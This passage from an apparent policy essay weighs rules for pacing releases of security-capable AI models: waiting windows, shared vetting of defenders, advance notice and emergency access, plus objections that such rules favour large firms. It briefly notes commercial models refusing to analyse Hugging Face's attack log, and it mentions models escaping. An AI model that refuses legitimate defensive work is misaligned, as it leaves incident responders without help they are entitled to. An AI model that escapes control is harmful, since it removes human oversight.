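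Lifland is more hopeful about waiting periods. Anthropic has said it will try one of 14 days. If it kept doing so as AI took over more of the research, the forecasting model estimates that full automation of AI research would be delayed by a median of about two weeks. In the same group's forecasts, waiting two weeks before using a finished model therefore has several times the effect of delaying the start of the next one by six weeks. These forecasts are uncertain and concern AI research, but they lend some support to the defender-first window, which also delays the use of a finished model.

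The clearest case of joint restraint came in December, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called such a joint statement rare.

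Conditions for cooperation were unusually good. Neither company loses sales by keeping a mathematical result secret. Replacement standards based on different mathematics already exist, and both companies now plan to move their own systems to them by mid-2027 instead of several years from now. The government could act as a go-between. A defender-first window would offer none of these advantages, because what the companies keep secret is also what they sell. The companies also conceded, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and this limit applies to release rules too.

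Talks between the United States and China have made less progress. In September the two countries set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After a second meeting in November, Trump spoke of joint guardrails without giving details. Either country could use the hotline to warn the other that a model had escaped or an attack was spreading, but it would not have delayed the release of GLM-5.3. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so an American rule cannot produce a window much longer than that. Lifland thinks international coordination is probably necessary. However, he is worried about aligning superintelligent AI, which he expects to require many years of slower progress, while a release rule for security models needs only months.

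### Four possible rules

Competition law complicates almost any agreement between the companies themselves. It generally forbids rivals to agree on limits to what they sell, because such deals usually hurt customers. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The same window is much safer legally if a regulator sets it, because companies that obey a government's rule are not making a deal with one another.

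A release rule is easier to verify than a promise to train more slowly, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. But outsiders cannot easily see how skilled the model is, how strong its safeguards are or whom the company has privately given access. Amodei's embedded evaluators could check this, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. A neutral tester would also have to measure skill, since companies run benchmarks such as ExploitGym under different conditions.

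The table compares four rules that governments or companies might adopt.

| Rule | Companies needed | Verification | Competition law | Cost to companies | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum window, tied to patches shipped | All with a comparable model | Hard: fixes are public, but many reported flaws are not | Serious problem without a government rule | High | One outside release can defeat it |
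| Shared vetting of defenders | Two or more | Possible through audits | Some risk, if a rejected applicant loses every supplier | Low | Can vet early users only |
| Advance notice | Two or more | Easy after the release | Serious problem if rivals tell each other, small through an agency | Moderate | Could take part |
| Emergency access for responders | One | Easy, by testing the service | Little risk | Low | Responders can run the model themselves |

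The minimum window would help defenders most, and it is the hardest to agree on. A window is useful only if defenders finish something before it ends, which is a reason to tie it to patches. But if a company could not release its model until maintainers had fixed half the flaws it had reported, it would have to wait until about the summer of 2028, assuming maintainers worked at the pace they were fixing Anthropic's reports in November. The rule would also penalize the company that searched hardest, and a company could end its window early by reporting fewer flaws.

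Arora's argument suggests a better version with a fixed limit. The window could last at most 90 days, and end sooner if fixes for a named list of software, such as the main browsers and operating systems, had reached most users, or if a neutral tester found a comparable open-weight model. A 90-day window for Mythos Preview would have ended before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Defining "comparable" would be hard, since Anthropic and Epoch AI disagreed about GLM-5.3. Ninety days is shorter than the best window in most versions of Landolt's game, but a shorter promise is easier for a company to keep.

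Shared vetting would require less of the companies. The Postbox researcher would prove her identity once and could then use either company's models on similar terms. If one company expelled a customer for misuse, the other would know. The two companies' early customer lists overlapped, so a shared check would also avoid some duplicate work.

Sharing the checks also concentrates the risk. If two companies each wrongly approve 2% of impostors, and their mistakes are independent, an impostor who applies to both has about a 4% chance of getting into at least one. With a single shared check, the chance falls to 2%, but an impostor who passes gets access to both companies' models. The companies could limit the damage by sharing only identity checks and records of expulsions, and by deciding separately who can use the most dangerous models. Applicants would need a way to appeal, because one mistaken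 rejection could deny a legitimate defender access at every participating company.

In the game, giving rivals notice of a release would encourage them to announce sooner. If Anthropic told OpenAI on 1 March that it would release a model on 1 April, OpenAI could bring its own announcement forward to 25 March. Exchanging release plans directly would also be legally risky. It would be better to notify a government agency, which the June order already encourages for up to 30 days, and have the agency warn software makers. Mozilla could then find people to write fixes, and the company that runs the clinic's systems could schedule an early visit. A foreign developer is unlikely to notify Washington, but Z.ai gave a similar warning by announcing GLM-5.3 two weeks before it released the weights.

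Emergency access is the easiest rule to adopt because a company could start tomorrow on its own. It would have helped Hugging Face when commercial models refused to analyse its attack log. A company could register incident-response teams in advance and staff a desk that answers within the hour. It could also restrict the model to reading logs, listing stolen keys and reconstructing events. Attackers have pretended to be security testers before, and an impostor would gain little from such a model. The only thing the companies might need to agree on is a common registration form, so that a victim would not have to apply to each of them during an attack.

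### Would a rule protect the largest companies?

Critics suspect that coordination would mostly serve the companies that ask for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had both responded favourably to Amodei's pacing plan, but Karpf objected to an industry regulating itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". Critics could also cite Amodei's claim, in his case for pacing, that companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

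A release rule could entrench large firms in at least two ways. First, compliance has fixed costs. If outside evaluators, vetting staff and secure access cost £20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of £10 billion and 20% for one with sales of £100 million. Second, a window takes away a newcomer's best opportunity, which is to serve customers whom a rival keeps waiting. The payoff of 4 in the game is the reward for doing this, and a small company might use it to get established. If every company has to wait, the customers are more likely to stay where they are.

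The rule could apply only above a high level of measured skill, which few small companies reach. Anthropic similarly asks in its policy that regulation spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A fixed limit of 90 days would also cap the advantage a large firm could gain. Shared vetting and emergency access should help smaller defenders, who have the least time to fill in several sets of forms. The present arrangement, in which each company picks its own customers, already favours big organisations.

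That reply answers the objection about cost fairly well, but it is weaker on the newcomer's lost opportunity, because a small company that did build a frontier model would have the most to gain from opening it to the public early. A regulator could reduce the problem by letting such a company release to vetted defenders on the same day as other companies, so that it could compete for those customers during the window and for the public afterwards.

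Karpf objects to who writes the rule, and no choice of threshold can answer that objection. To answer it, an agency would have to publish the skill test, the list of protected software and the reasons for each exception, and let companies and defenders challenge them. The June arrangements fell well short of that. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved organisations, it did not disclose their names or what kinds of organisations they were.
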